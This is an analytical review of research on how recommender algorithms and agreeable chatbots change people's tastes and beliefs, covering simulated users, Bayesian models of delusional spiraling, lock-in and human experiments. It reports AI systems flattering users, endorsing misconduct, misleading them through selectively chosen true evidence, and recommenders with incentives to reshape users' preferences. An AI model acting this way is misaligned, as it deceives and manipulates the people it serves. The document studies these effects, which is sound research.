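A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer tastes from simulated users' slates and choices, and used it to estimate the same scores. The estimates correctly ranked the penalised long-horizon policy above the unpenalised one, but they made the unpenalised policy look much less harmful than it was. Its estimated sum was 8.91 when the true sum was 6.33, and its estimated engagement by taste under random recommendations was +2.05 when the true figure was −1.09.

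### Removing the incentive from an outer loop

The simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues built has ten types of user and ten types of article. Ten numbers $w$ describe a user type's interests. Each time the recommender shows article type $k$, interest in that type rises and the model rescales the list to length 1:

$$w \leftarrow \frac{w + 0.003\,e_k}{\lVert w + 0.003\,e_k \rVert},$$

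where $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. User types that like what they see also become more loyal and visit more often. The recommender is a small neural network that learns only to predict the next click. In some runs, population-based training supplies an outer loop, which compares 20 such networks every ten steps and copies the most accurate.

In 20 matched trials, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further with the outer loop than without it. The audience changed too, and after a few hundred steps it usually consisted almost entirely of one user type.

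The outer loop also made the networks more accurate, so the extra drift might have come from accuracy rather than an incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared networks at the same accuracy. Networks with the outer loop caused less drift than those without it when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. They infer that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the incentive. They also stress that users shift in this environment "by construction", so the experiment tests only whether an outer loop makes the shift larger.

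Farquhar and colleagues used the same environment to see what happens without the incentive. They ran it for 2,000 steps with ten recommendations per step, and repeated this with 100 random seeds. They applied their path-specific objective to the outer loop's scores. They tried all three kinds of default for users' interests: the starting values, the values under a random policy, and a simple rule by which each user's favourite topic grows slightly.

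All three slowed the drift by similar amounts, though the random-policy default did slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, and users' loyalty changed as before, which was intended. But the drift continued, and even a completely random recommender caused some. Context swapping reduced drift at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the networks more accurate and ended with more drift.

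Accuracy is enough to cause the drift that remains. An accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite topic, and in this environment people become more interested in whatever they see. For example, if a user type starts out equally interested in all ten topics, its interests form an angle of about 72° with any single topic. By the update rule above, about 700 showings of one topic would reduce that angle to 10°. Farquhar and colleagues' runs contained 20,000 recommendations, or 2,000 for each user type if all types visited equally often, so interests could drift this far without any incentive to change them.

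### How far people moved, and which way

Both papers measure drift by *cosine distance*, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between a user type's starting interests and its current ones. This measures how far interests moved but not whether different user types moved in the same direction. If two user types each turn by 40°, both have a cosine distance of 0.23, even if one turned towards celebrity news and the other towards politics.

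The random recommender adds an average of 0.0003 to a user's interest in every topic at each showing, so it pulls all users towards equal interest in all topics. An accurate recommender narrows each user's interests to her favourite topic. Cosine distance measures both effects as drift, without distinguishing between them.

The two papers therefore show that users' interests keep changing once the incentive is gone, but they don't show a common direction. To test for one, the researchers could average the changes across user types and then measure the length of the average, or count which topics gained interest. In this environment, they would probably find that accurate recommenders narrow every user's interests, but around different topics for different users. That would still be a consistent effect, and they could detect it by measuring how concentrated each user's interests are.

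### Where greed and foresight lead to the same place

A longer horizon can also change how fast people drift without changing where they end up. Jiang and colleagues tested five recommenders on their simulated user, whose clicks strengthen her interest in some items and weaken it in others. They ran each recommender 30 times for 5,000 steps, and it showed her five items at each step.

The most far-sighted recommender is given the degree to which each item reinforces interest and always shows the five highest-ranked items, which maximises clicks in the long run. A greedy one is given the user's exact current interests and shows the five items she likes most now. Two others learn from her clicks, using standard methods that mix showing items that have worked with trying new ones. The fifth picks items at random.

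The user's interests changed fastest under the far-sighted recommender, followed by the greedy one, the two learners, and random display. But under all except random display, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five most reinforcing items.

In this model, a recommender has little need to plan. Interest in a self-reinforcing item grows as the recommender shows it, so the item rises in the greedy ranking too. Unlike converting Bob the conspiracy theorist, promoting such an item doesn't require accepting an early loss for a later gain, so a short horizon offers little protection.

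Better knowledge of the user also sped up the drift. After 20,000 steps, a larger choice of items had sped up the drift under the two recommenders that knew the user perfectly, but slowed it under random display and under the two learners, which needed more time to explore.

### When the tastes themselves stay fixed

Carroll and colleagues cite a simulation paper by Jiang and colleagues and two others for the claim that even myopic systems can influence users in systematically undesirable ways. The two others support a narrower claim, because users' underlying preferences can't change in either simulation.

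*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users whose preferences are fixed, so the recommender can change only what they consume. In each round, ten new items arrive and each user consumes one item. To choose, a user multiplies what she knows of each item's value to her by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is the item's place in the recommended list, and takes the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place must therefore seem 6.3 times as valuable as the one in first place before she will choose it.

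The researchers paired each user with the one the system scored as most similar. They measured each pair's overlap as the number of items both had consumed divided by the number at least one had consumed. They compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that was given every item's true value to every user.

In one set-up, the recommender trained once after 50 rounds and then stayed fixed for another 50. Users became slightly more alike soon after training, then returned to the level of similarity seen with an ideal recommender. In the other set-up, the recommender retrained in each of the last 90 of 100 rounds. Every method except random display made users more alike than the ideal recommender did. This extra similarity kept growing without a matching gain in value to users, and users who got less value from the system had generally become more like the users they were paired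 with.

The first set-up is the relevant one for a fixed policy, and there the effect faded. One likely reason is that a recommender trained once can only offer items that existed at the time, and users in this model never consume an item twice. A platform with a constant supply of similar items might not run out. Still, these results are more informative about retraining than about fixed rules.

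The third paper, *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, does report a direction of change. Its simulation starts with about a million real film ratings from 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers retrained three recommendation methods and added some of the recommended films to users' profiles.

Women made up 28% of the users and had supplied 25% of the ratings. Over the rounds, the mix of genres in their profiles moved towards the initial average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. Men's profiles moved slightly away from that average. The two groups' profiles became much more alike, and women's ended up further from where they started than men's did.

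This consistent shift towards the majority is in the system's record of people's tastes. According to the paper, their intrinsic preferences do not change. The simulated users pick films by their place in the list, whatever their own tastes, so nothing in the model could move their profiles back towards those tastes. The same is true of the automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations.

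### Language models as simulated users

Some newer simulations let users follow the recommender only part of the time. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a user picks from the recommended list with probability $\eta$ and otherwise chooses by a separate model fitted to real behaviour. *EchoTrace* (2026) feeds recommendations from language models back into the data for later rounds. A setting $\alpha$ controls what share of the recommendations enters the data, and the same user's real actions from that period replace the rest.

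A person's own choices can reduce the drift a feed causes. Simulations in which users always choose from the recommended list omit this effect.

Researchers have also begun to simulate users' reactions with a language model instead of equations. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a profile based on a real person's history, a short-term memory of the last few rounds and a longer-term memory. The language model receives these along with the list of recommended items and picks an item. The profile can change during the simulation, but it stays anchored to the original preferences.

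With this design, nobody has to decide in advance whether repetition makes people keen or bored. But the anchor includes the user's original tastes in the model's input every round, which tends to pull the simulated user back toward them. If simulated users stay close to their starting tastes, the design may be the reason.

The language model's biases are a bigger problem. *SR-Agent* (2026) cites an evaluation by Yoon and colleagues, which found that language models playing users can deviate systematically from human behaviour. In a simulation of drift, even a small systematic error can accumulate. Suppose the model reacts to each cheerful story slightly more favourably than a real reader would. Over hundreds of rounds, the simulated reader would develop a taste for cheerful news that looked just like an effect of the feed.

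Running the same simulated users with a random recommender and subtracting the result would remove this error only if the error were equally large under both policies. It would be larger under the policy being tested if that policy showed more cheerful stories, because the model would overreact more often.

### What a simulated user can establish

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a myopic policy with no shaping incentive still pushed people systematically, so the incentive isn't necessary for such a push. The results are also fairly consistent across simulations in how policies compare. The incentive increased the shift in Carroll and colleagues' model and in Farquhar and colleagues', and planning made interests change faster in Jiang and colleagues'. The models differ in how people react, so this pattern doesn't depend on a single equation.

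This result depends on the models' shared assumption that changed users are more rewarding. If influence made people tap less later, as clickbait does, a far-sighted policy could cause less harm than a myopic one. The direction of drift depends even more on the assumptions. If the users in Krueger and colleagues' model grew bored of what they saw, with each showing reducing their interest by 0.003, the same accurate recommender would even out their interests instead of narrowing them.

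The size of the effect depends almost entirely on the simulation's inputs. The figure of 0.003 isn't based on measurements of real readers. With 0.0003, the user type that needed about 700 showings to become absorbed in one topic would need about 7,000, and the simulation gives no reason to prefer either figure. A step also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of real time, so the ten steps in Carroll and colleagues' model could represent ten videos or ten months.

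## A model of a user talking to an agreeable chatbot

Researchers who simulated recommenders had to decide how people react to what they see. For questions of fact, probability theory already defines how a rational person should respond to evidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use this to model the user in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (February 2026). Their simulated chatbot supports whatever the user has just said. It has no position of its own and plans no further than its next reply, but it can still make the user certain of something false.

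### One round of the conversation

The user wants to know which of two hypotheses is true, for example whether vaccines are safe, and she starts out undecided at 50%. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, restates the model and breaks each round into four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she gives the falsehood a 70% chance, she voices it 70% of the time.
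2. The bot privately looks at two data points. Each one favours the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one data point. With probability $\pi$, the *sycophancy rate*, it chooses the report that most raises her confidence in the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

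In the basic version, the user is *naive*, meaning she assumes every report is impartial. Chandra and colleagues study a bot that can invent data and a *factual* bot that must choose between two true data points. If neither supports the user's opinion, the factual bot has to report one that goes against it.

The policy is fixed, since neither $\pi$ nor the rule changes. The third step gives the sycophantic bot an incentive to change the user within the round, because it maximises her confidence. But a naive user would get the same reports from a much simpler rule, which is to mention a data point that fits what she just said and make one up if necessary and allowed. This rule doesn't refer to her beliefs, so the effect on her doesn't depend on the incentive.

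### Tipping points

The arithmetic below uses Chandra and colleagues' parameters but does not come from their paper.

A report that favours the falsehood is $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ times as likely if the falsehood holds as if the truth does. It therefore multiplies the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5, and a report for the truth divides them by 1.5, so only the net number of reports matters. Eleven net reports for the falsehood take an undecided user to odds of $1.5^{11} \approx 86$, or a probability of 98.9%, and the twelfth takes her past 99%.

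Let $q$ be her current credence in the falsehood. A fully sycophantic bot that may invent data always backs the opinion she voices, so its next report favours the falsehood with probability $q$. Above 50% she can expect to move further towards the falsehood, and below 50% towards the truth. For other sycophancy rates the probability is

$$\pi q + 0.4(1-\pi),$$

which exceeds one half when $q > 0.4 + 0.1/\pi$. At a rate of 80%, the tipping point is 52.5%. If the rate is below one in six, the formula gives a value above 1, so there is no tipping point.

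The factual bot has less room. If the user voices the falsehood, the bot can support her unless both data points favour the truth, so it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. If she voices the truth, it has to report against her only when both data points favour the falsehood, which has probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$. With full sycophancy, the chance of a report for the falsehood is

$$0.64q + 0.16(1-q) = 0.16 + 0.48q,$$

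and this passes one half at a credence of about 71%.

A user who is certain of the falsehood hears a factual bot support it with probability $0.4 + 0.24\pi$, which exceeds one half only if the sycophancy rate $\pi$ is above about 42%. Below that rate, the bot moves users towards the truth on average whatever they currently believe, but slowly if they lean the wrong way. A user who is nearly certain of the falsehood moves back by an average of 0.2 net reports per round with an impartial bot, but by only 0.056 with a factual bot that is sycophantic 30% of the time. If a run of misleading data has led her to that belief, she takes more than three times as long to recover each step as she would with the impartial bot.

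The net number of reports is a random walk, so we can also work out the exact chance that it ever reaches twelve for the falsehood:

| Bot | Tipping point | Chance of ever passing 99% in the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | None | 0.8% |
| 10% sycophantic, true data only | None | 1.3% |
| 10% sycophantic, may invent data | None | 3.3% |
| 100% sycophantic, true data only | 71% | 15% |
| 80% sycophantic, may invent data | 52.5% | 44% |
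| 100% sycophantic, may invent data | 50% | 50% |

(The figures are for a naive user who starts undecided and talks without limit. The smallest ones would be lower for a conversation of 100 rounds.)

### False certainty in the simulations

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate and counted how many users became more than 99% confident of the falsehood. Half did when the bot was fully sycophantic and could invent data. Other users became confident of the truth, so averaging over all users hides most of the change. As in the Pólya urn, the first few rounds largely determine which belief each user ends up with.

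The rate was significantly higher than with an impartial bot even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. There is no tipping point at 10%, so the extra cases must come from chance streaks of misleading reports that the bot was slow to correct. Konigsberg reran the model with 50 rounds, and users ended above 99% in 44.5% of runs at a sycophancy rate of 80% and in 50.6% at full sycophancy, very close to the exact figures above.

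A bot that invents data might mislead the user through its false reports alone, without any sycophancy. To separate the two effects, Chandra and colleagues simulated a bot that makes errors at the same rate but ignores her opinion. Sycophantic errors generally caused more false certainty than these random ones. If random errors are equally likely to favour either side, the chance of a report for the falsehood is $0.4 + 0.1\pi$, which never exceeds one half, so such a bot has no tipping point. It can still mislead someone who believes everything it reports. If every report were a coin toss, an undecided user would have about a 23% chance of becoming more than 99% confident in the falsehood at some point in 100 rounds. But further coin tosses could just as easily lower her confidence again, whereas a sycophantic bot would keep it high.

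The factual bot caused less false certainty than either of the bots that invent data. But its rate of false certainty also rose with $\pi$, and was significantly above the impartial bot's even at $\pi$ = 10%. This bot tells the user only true things and misleads her only by choosing which data point to mention, just as a feed can frighten someone with accurate crime reports.

### A user who suspects flattery

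Chandra and colleagues next consider an *informed* user, who knows that the bot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often. At the start she considers every value of $\pi$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After each reply she updates her beliefs about both the question and the bot. For example, if the bot keeps agreeing with her even when she changes sides, she infers that it is sycophantic and gives its reports less weight.

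This user did much better at every sycophancy rate, but she could still be misled. With a bot that could invent data, her risk of false certainty was significantly above the impartial baseline for sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%. The risk declined from 60% upwards, because frequent flattery is easy to detect. She concludes that a very sycophantic bot's answers are uninformative, and her belief stays near 50%. Bots in the middle range mislead her more because they are informative often enough to deserve some trust.

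Random errors generally misled the informed user less than sycophantic ones did. The exception was at error rates of 80% or more, where random errors were harder for her to detect because they didn't follow her opinions.

Restricting the bot to true data helped users who trusted it, but the factual bot misled the informed user more effectively than bots that could invent things. Her risk was still significantly above the baseline at sycophancy rates of 20% and higher. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces, which would give a suspicious user less evidence of sycophancy.

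Konigsberg found almost no false certainty among informed users, with rates below 0.2% throughout. This doesn't contradict the original result, because he ran only 800 to 1,500 conversations per setting, too few to detect a small increase. At a rate of 0.2%, only two users in 1,000 conversations would become falsely certain.

Konigsberg then added a second person, who never uses the chatbot but has a ten-round conversation with someone who has. In each round, the user comes up with a data point that fits her beliefs, and the listener treats it as honest evidence. When the user was naive and the bot fully sycophantic, the listener ended up 11.4 percentage points less confident of the truth than when the bot was impartial. For informed users, the difference was 9.8 points. Konigsberg concludes that suspicion protects the user but not the people she talks to, because her beliefs sound moderate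 and their bias is hidden.

Most of that figure has a simpler explanation. In the model, a listener who hears ten reports from someone certain of the truth ends up at 65% on average. If the reports come from someone who is still undecided, they favour both sides equally and the listener stays at 50% on average. An informed user who has learned nothing from a flattering bot therefore has nothing to pass on. The listener misses information that a user of an impartial bot would have shared, but doesn't absorb a bias.

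### How much depends on the starting point

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* says the model's biggest caveat is its distance from real conditions, since it reduces complex beliefs to a binary question and people to ideal reasoners. The user in the model also has no source of information except the bot and can't end the conversation.

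Other sources would help, though perhaps not enough. If she also gets one honest report per round from elsewhere, as informative as the bot's data, the tipping point for a fully sycophantic bot that invents data rises from 50% to 60%. Removing that tipping point takes more than five honest reports per round. For a factual bot, one honest report per round raises the tipping point from 71% to 92%, and two remove it. Leaving early also limits the damage. After ten rounds, a user who starts undecided can't be more than 98.3% confident, whatever the bot said. But she may well come back the next day with the beliefs she left with.

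The assumption that the user starts undecided seems to deserve more attention. People rarely begin at 50% on whether they are trapped in a false universe, a case that both Konigsberg and The Decoder describe. Suppose a user gives the falsehood a 1.1% chance, as if she had started at 50% and then heard eleven more reports for the truth than for the falsehood. When she talks to a fully sycophantic bot, she almost always states the true view, and the bot agrees. Her chance of ever becoming 99% confident of the falsehood is then less than one in a trillion, compared with about one in 11,000 with an impartial bot. The model implies that flattery protects users who start with sensible views.

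This result depends on people voicing an opinion with a probability equal to their confidence in it. Someone who finds an outlandish idea exciting may bring it up in every message while hardly believing it. If the bot supported the idea each time and she took each report at face value, her confidence in it would rise from 1.1% to above 99% in 23 rounds. What a person chooses to talk about could therefore matter more than her initial beliefs, but the model doesn't represent that choice separately.

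Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how robust real people can be. That limit may not hold, because the naive user is ideal only given her false assumption that the bot is impartial. A real person who forgets half of what a chatbot told her, or never quite trusted it, could do better. The model does show that spirals can happen without careless reasoning, but not how often they happen to real people.

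### A bot that samples from the user's hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths (2026) model a milder kind of agreement in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. A user states a hypothesis, and the bot generates an example as if that hypothesis were true. She mistakes it for an example from the real world. For instance, she may suspect that a hidden rule for number triples is "even numbers increasing by two". The bot then offers 8-10-12, which fits her rule and so seems to confirm it.

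With the probabilities from Chandra and colleagues' model, this bot would favour the falsehood in 60% of its reports when she voices the falsehood and in 40% when she voices the truth. The overall chance is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.$$

If she were 90% confident in the falsehood, the bot would support it 58% of the time, compared with 90% for a bot that always backs her.

This is also exactly how often she expects to hear it, and evidence that arrives at the expected rate doesn't change a rational person's beliefs on average. Batista and Griffiths prove this in general. Averaged over many conversations, her probability for each hypothesis stays the same, although in each conversation she becomes more and more certain of one of them. If a thousand people each start with a 69% credence in the falsehood, about 690 end up certain of it and 310 certain of the truth. With Chandra and colleagues'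 fully sycophantic bot, about 900 would end up certain of the falsehood.

In both models, the bot makes people certain without good reason. In Batista and Griffiths' model, a person's final belief is as likely to be right as her initial guess was, while in the other, the bot also pushes her further towards whichever side she already favours. The difference is largest for outlandish ideas. Among people who initially give a falsehood a 1.1% chance of being true, about one in ninety would end up believing it under Batista and Griffiths' bot, and practically nobody would under the other. In their model, people can therefore come to hold outlandish beliefs without repeatedly bringing them up. Batista and Griffiths also ran a rule-guessing experiment with 557 people, in which an unmodified chatbot raised confidence about as much as one told to confirm the participant's guess.

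### Adding a pull back

Chandra and colleagues' user has no restoring force. Between rounds her belief stays where the last report left it. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add one. They describe her belief by the logarithm of her odds on the falsehood, $x$, which is zero when she is undecided. In the symmetric case, where she has no natural inclination to either side, it changes at the rate

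$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax - 2r\sinh x.$$

The first term is the feedback. Its strength $a$ is the product of how strongly the bot echoes her and how much she enjoys flattery. The second is her own tendency to return to an undecided state, with strength $r$. ($\sinh x$ is close to $x$ for small values but grows exponentially for large ones.)

If $a$ is below $2r$, she always returns to 50%. Above that threshold, she settles on one of two stable beliefs, one on each side of 50%. She doesn't become certain, because the restoring force grows quickly. With $r = 0.5$, for example, the threshold is $a = 1$, and the equation gives stable beliefs of 84% at $a = 1.5$ and 90% at $a = 2$. A bot that picks true evidence to suit her effectively adds to $a$, so it can push her over the threshold even if its echoing alone would not. Strong enough outside evidence removes the false stable state and moves her back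 to the truth.

The two models have different implications for mild sycophancy. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a sycophancy rate of only 10% adds some risk. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, feedback below the threshold leaves the user's stable belief unchanged, so reducing sycophancy far enough would be as good as eliminating it. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether people's beliefs return, and how quickly. Ghosh and colleagues assume a value for $r$ and do not measure it.

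*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It reports a statistical model fitted to the chat logs of 19 people with delusional beliefs. After a chatbot message endorsed a delusion, the user was more likely to endorse one too, but this influence halved in less than one of the user's turns. The influence of the user's own earlier messages halved in about 2.4 turns. This pattern doesn't fit well with a permanent change of belief after every reply. But what people write is only a rough guide to what they believe, and the influence of frequent messages can build up faster than it fades. The study is also correlational, so something else may have affected both sides of the conversation.

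The largest accumulated influence in these logs was the effect of the chatbot's messages on its own later ones. Chandra and colleagues' bot responds only to the user's latest opinion and does not remember what it said before. A real chatbot reads the whole conversation, so it may carry on with a delusion after the user has begun to doubt it.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, propose software that pulls users back from false confidence. They reuse Chandra and colleagues' simulation and argue that a chatbot can't distinguish people who want the truth from people who want validation, because both send the same messages. When the bot was sycophantic 90% of the time and the user had no protection, she became more than 90% confident in the falsehood within 50 rounds in 53.6% of simulated conversations. One remedy moved her beliefs 30% of the way back to complete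 uncertainty whenever she became confident too quickly, which reduced the figure to 16.6%. Another saved her beliefs at healthy moments and restored them later if she resisted correction, which reduced it to 9.0%.

These remedies edit the simulated user's beliefs directly, which no software can do to a person. The simulation therefore supports the claim that a restoring force would help, but it doesn't provide one. Beaumaster and Schrater also identify a way such a force could fail. A third remedy eliminated false certainty, but only by holding every simulated user's confidence at about 50%, so users didn't learn anything true either.

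### Lock-in without flattery

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) shows that a whole population can become certain of a falsehood even if the AI flatters nobody. The model has one AI and $N-1$ people who are all trying to estimate the same number, such as the average temperature of a lake. Everyone takes noisy measurements. The AI combines people's beliefs into its own and broadcasts the result, which people combine with their own measurements.

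People treat the AI as an independent source, although its belief partly consists of theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking it at face value. Each round trip multiplies old evidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this factor is more than 1, errors in the earliest measurements grow exponentially and overwhelm everything that people measure later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the population then never converges on the true value, while at 1 or below it certainly does.

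With 100 people, the condition is met if both weights exceed 0.1. With millions of users, it would be even easier to meet if trust stayed the same, but Qiu and colleagues caution that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, since a poll of five million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. They also leave open how much fact-checking and the AI's knowledge from other sources would counteract the loop.

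They then had 100 language-model agents discuss controversial topics with a central authority, another language model, which read and summarised all their opinions. On one topic, the agents' opinions began in two groups and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. The researchers had told the agents how far to trust the authority, so this is more an illustration than a test. In records of real ChatGPT use, they found sustained drops in the diversity of users' messages after some new model versions came out, but increases in other cases.

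An agreeable chatbot moves people apart, whereas lock-in makes their beliefs converge because everyone hears the same answer. Lock-in also requires the AI to keep learning from its users. If its developers stopped retraining it on users' beliefs, $\lambda_1$ would be zero and the population would find the true value, however much people trusted the AI. Chandra and colleagues' bot never learns from its users, so this precaution would have no effect on it.

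## Experiments on how chatbots change what people believe

Real people can doubt a chatbot, ignore it or ask someone else, so only experiments can show how much its agreement changes their beliefs. In most of these experiments, researchers prompted a model with fixed weights to agree, stay neutral or object. The model received no reward for what participants believed afterwards, so any change in their beliefs was incidental.

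### How agreeable the models are

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of actions in a set of statements about lying, forging signatures and similar conduct.

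The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. In the top-voted human reply, a commenter explained that the missing bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

In their summary, Cheng and colleagues say that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do. This figure must be in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design. The rates also count only answers that clearly took a side. For the advice requests, the median model gave 885 such answers to 3,027 questions, so the comparison leaves out about 70% of its answers.

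GPT-4o is now an old model. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their own experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. They found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer models. The comparison dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover later models.

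Results from opening messages may also understate the problem. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites one evaluation in which models that had once given in to a user often kept agreeing in later turns, and another that found longer interactions can increase sycophancy whatever their content.

### What one conversation does

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on the effects of this agreement. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four disputes taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

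| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, supposedly human or AI adviser | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

(Each figure is the average rating after agreement minus the average after criticism, on a 7-point scale.)

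The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. The effects didn't depend significantly on the tone of the reply or on whether people thought a human had written it. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

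It isn't clear how much of these gaps comes from agreement. Criticism may have made people less sure of themselves while agreement left them where they were. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove approving language from the first one's answers. In an experiment with 1,099 people, talking once to a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than talking to the neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues measured something slightly different from blame, so the two results are compatible. But the null result suggests that criticism accounts for part of the larger effects.

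A control group that discusses something else gives a clearer baseline. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), the first had 1,083 participants, most of whom talked to GPT-4o about gun control while a control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second covered abortion, immigration and healthcare with GPT-5. After brief conversations with a chatbot that validated their views, people held more extreme attitudes and were more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged their views had the opposite effect.

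In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while how much people enjoyed the conversation depended mostly on validation. A chatbot could therefore be much less flattering and still push people outward through the facts it chose, as the simulated bot that told only the truth did. However, Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models, which were not instructed to agree, had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments.

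A chatbot can also influence people by keeping them from changing their minds. In the rule-guessing experiment by Batista and Griffiths, the hidden rule was that all three numbers were even, and participants made three guesses in about five minutes. Among those who used an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. Another group saw triples that fitted the rule but were unrelated to their guesses. Of these participants, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points because the evidence kept contradicting their first ideas.

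People who used the unmodified chatbot hardly changed from where they started, but they ended up 62 points more confident than people who saw impartial evidence. The exact gap is a little uncertain because 16% of the impartial-evidence group never gave a final rating. A study that only measured people before and after using the chatbot would have missed most of its influence.

### When information outweighs agreement

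Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment found an inward push rather than an outward one. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest a portfolio, how much money to give to someone else or what the stock market would do. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either chatted with the standard chatbot, chatted with a version told to be more sycophantic or had no chat, and made their final choice.

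Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. The gap would grow if the chatbot pushed people further the way they were leaning. The standard chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. The gap shrank significantly in ten of the thirty tasks and grew significantly in only one. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted more polarisation.

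The more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't, about twice the standard chatbot's bias. It also reduced polarisation less, leaving a gap not significantly different from the gap with no chat. The most natural explanation is that sycophancy makes people's views more extreme while useful information moderates them. The standard chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, which fits this explanation.

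The balance may be worse in personal disputes, because the chatbot has only one side's account of the quarrel and so has less independent information with which to correct the user than it does about portfolios. It's also hard to say whether the smaller gap is an improvement in tasks without a correct answer. People's choices could move closer together because the chatbot reminded them of things they had overlooked, or because it drew everyone towards the answer it tends to give.

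### A fixed slant moves everyone the same way

While agreement pushes people with opposite views apart, a chatbot with its own slant pushes them all in one direction.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant configured to argue for one side. Its suggestions affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards. The survey took place in the same session, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

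A writer's views can shift even if she accepts only suggestions she agrees with. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. For example, someone who can think of arguments for and against social media might be shown only those against it. She could agree with each one and still finish with a more negative view than if she had written alone. *Reactive Writers* says that its work is not strictly causal and that more neutral predictive text may not have the same effect.

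Some slants don't come from anyone's instructions. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), in which Indian writers who used AI suggestions described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. Their writing shifted in a consistent direction, but it doesn't follow that they came to think of the festivals differently. Slanted text can also affect readers without changing the writer, and *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how such assistance alters readers' impressions of a writer and her views.

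A model's slant can also affect people in ordinary conversation. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people who talked to a language model by voice changed their opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade them, and the size and direction of the change depended on the model's stance. Without such instructions, people who initially disagreed with the model moved more than those who agreed. The results were largely the same when people with extreme opinions, who have more room to move back than to move further out, were excluded.

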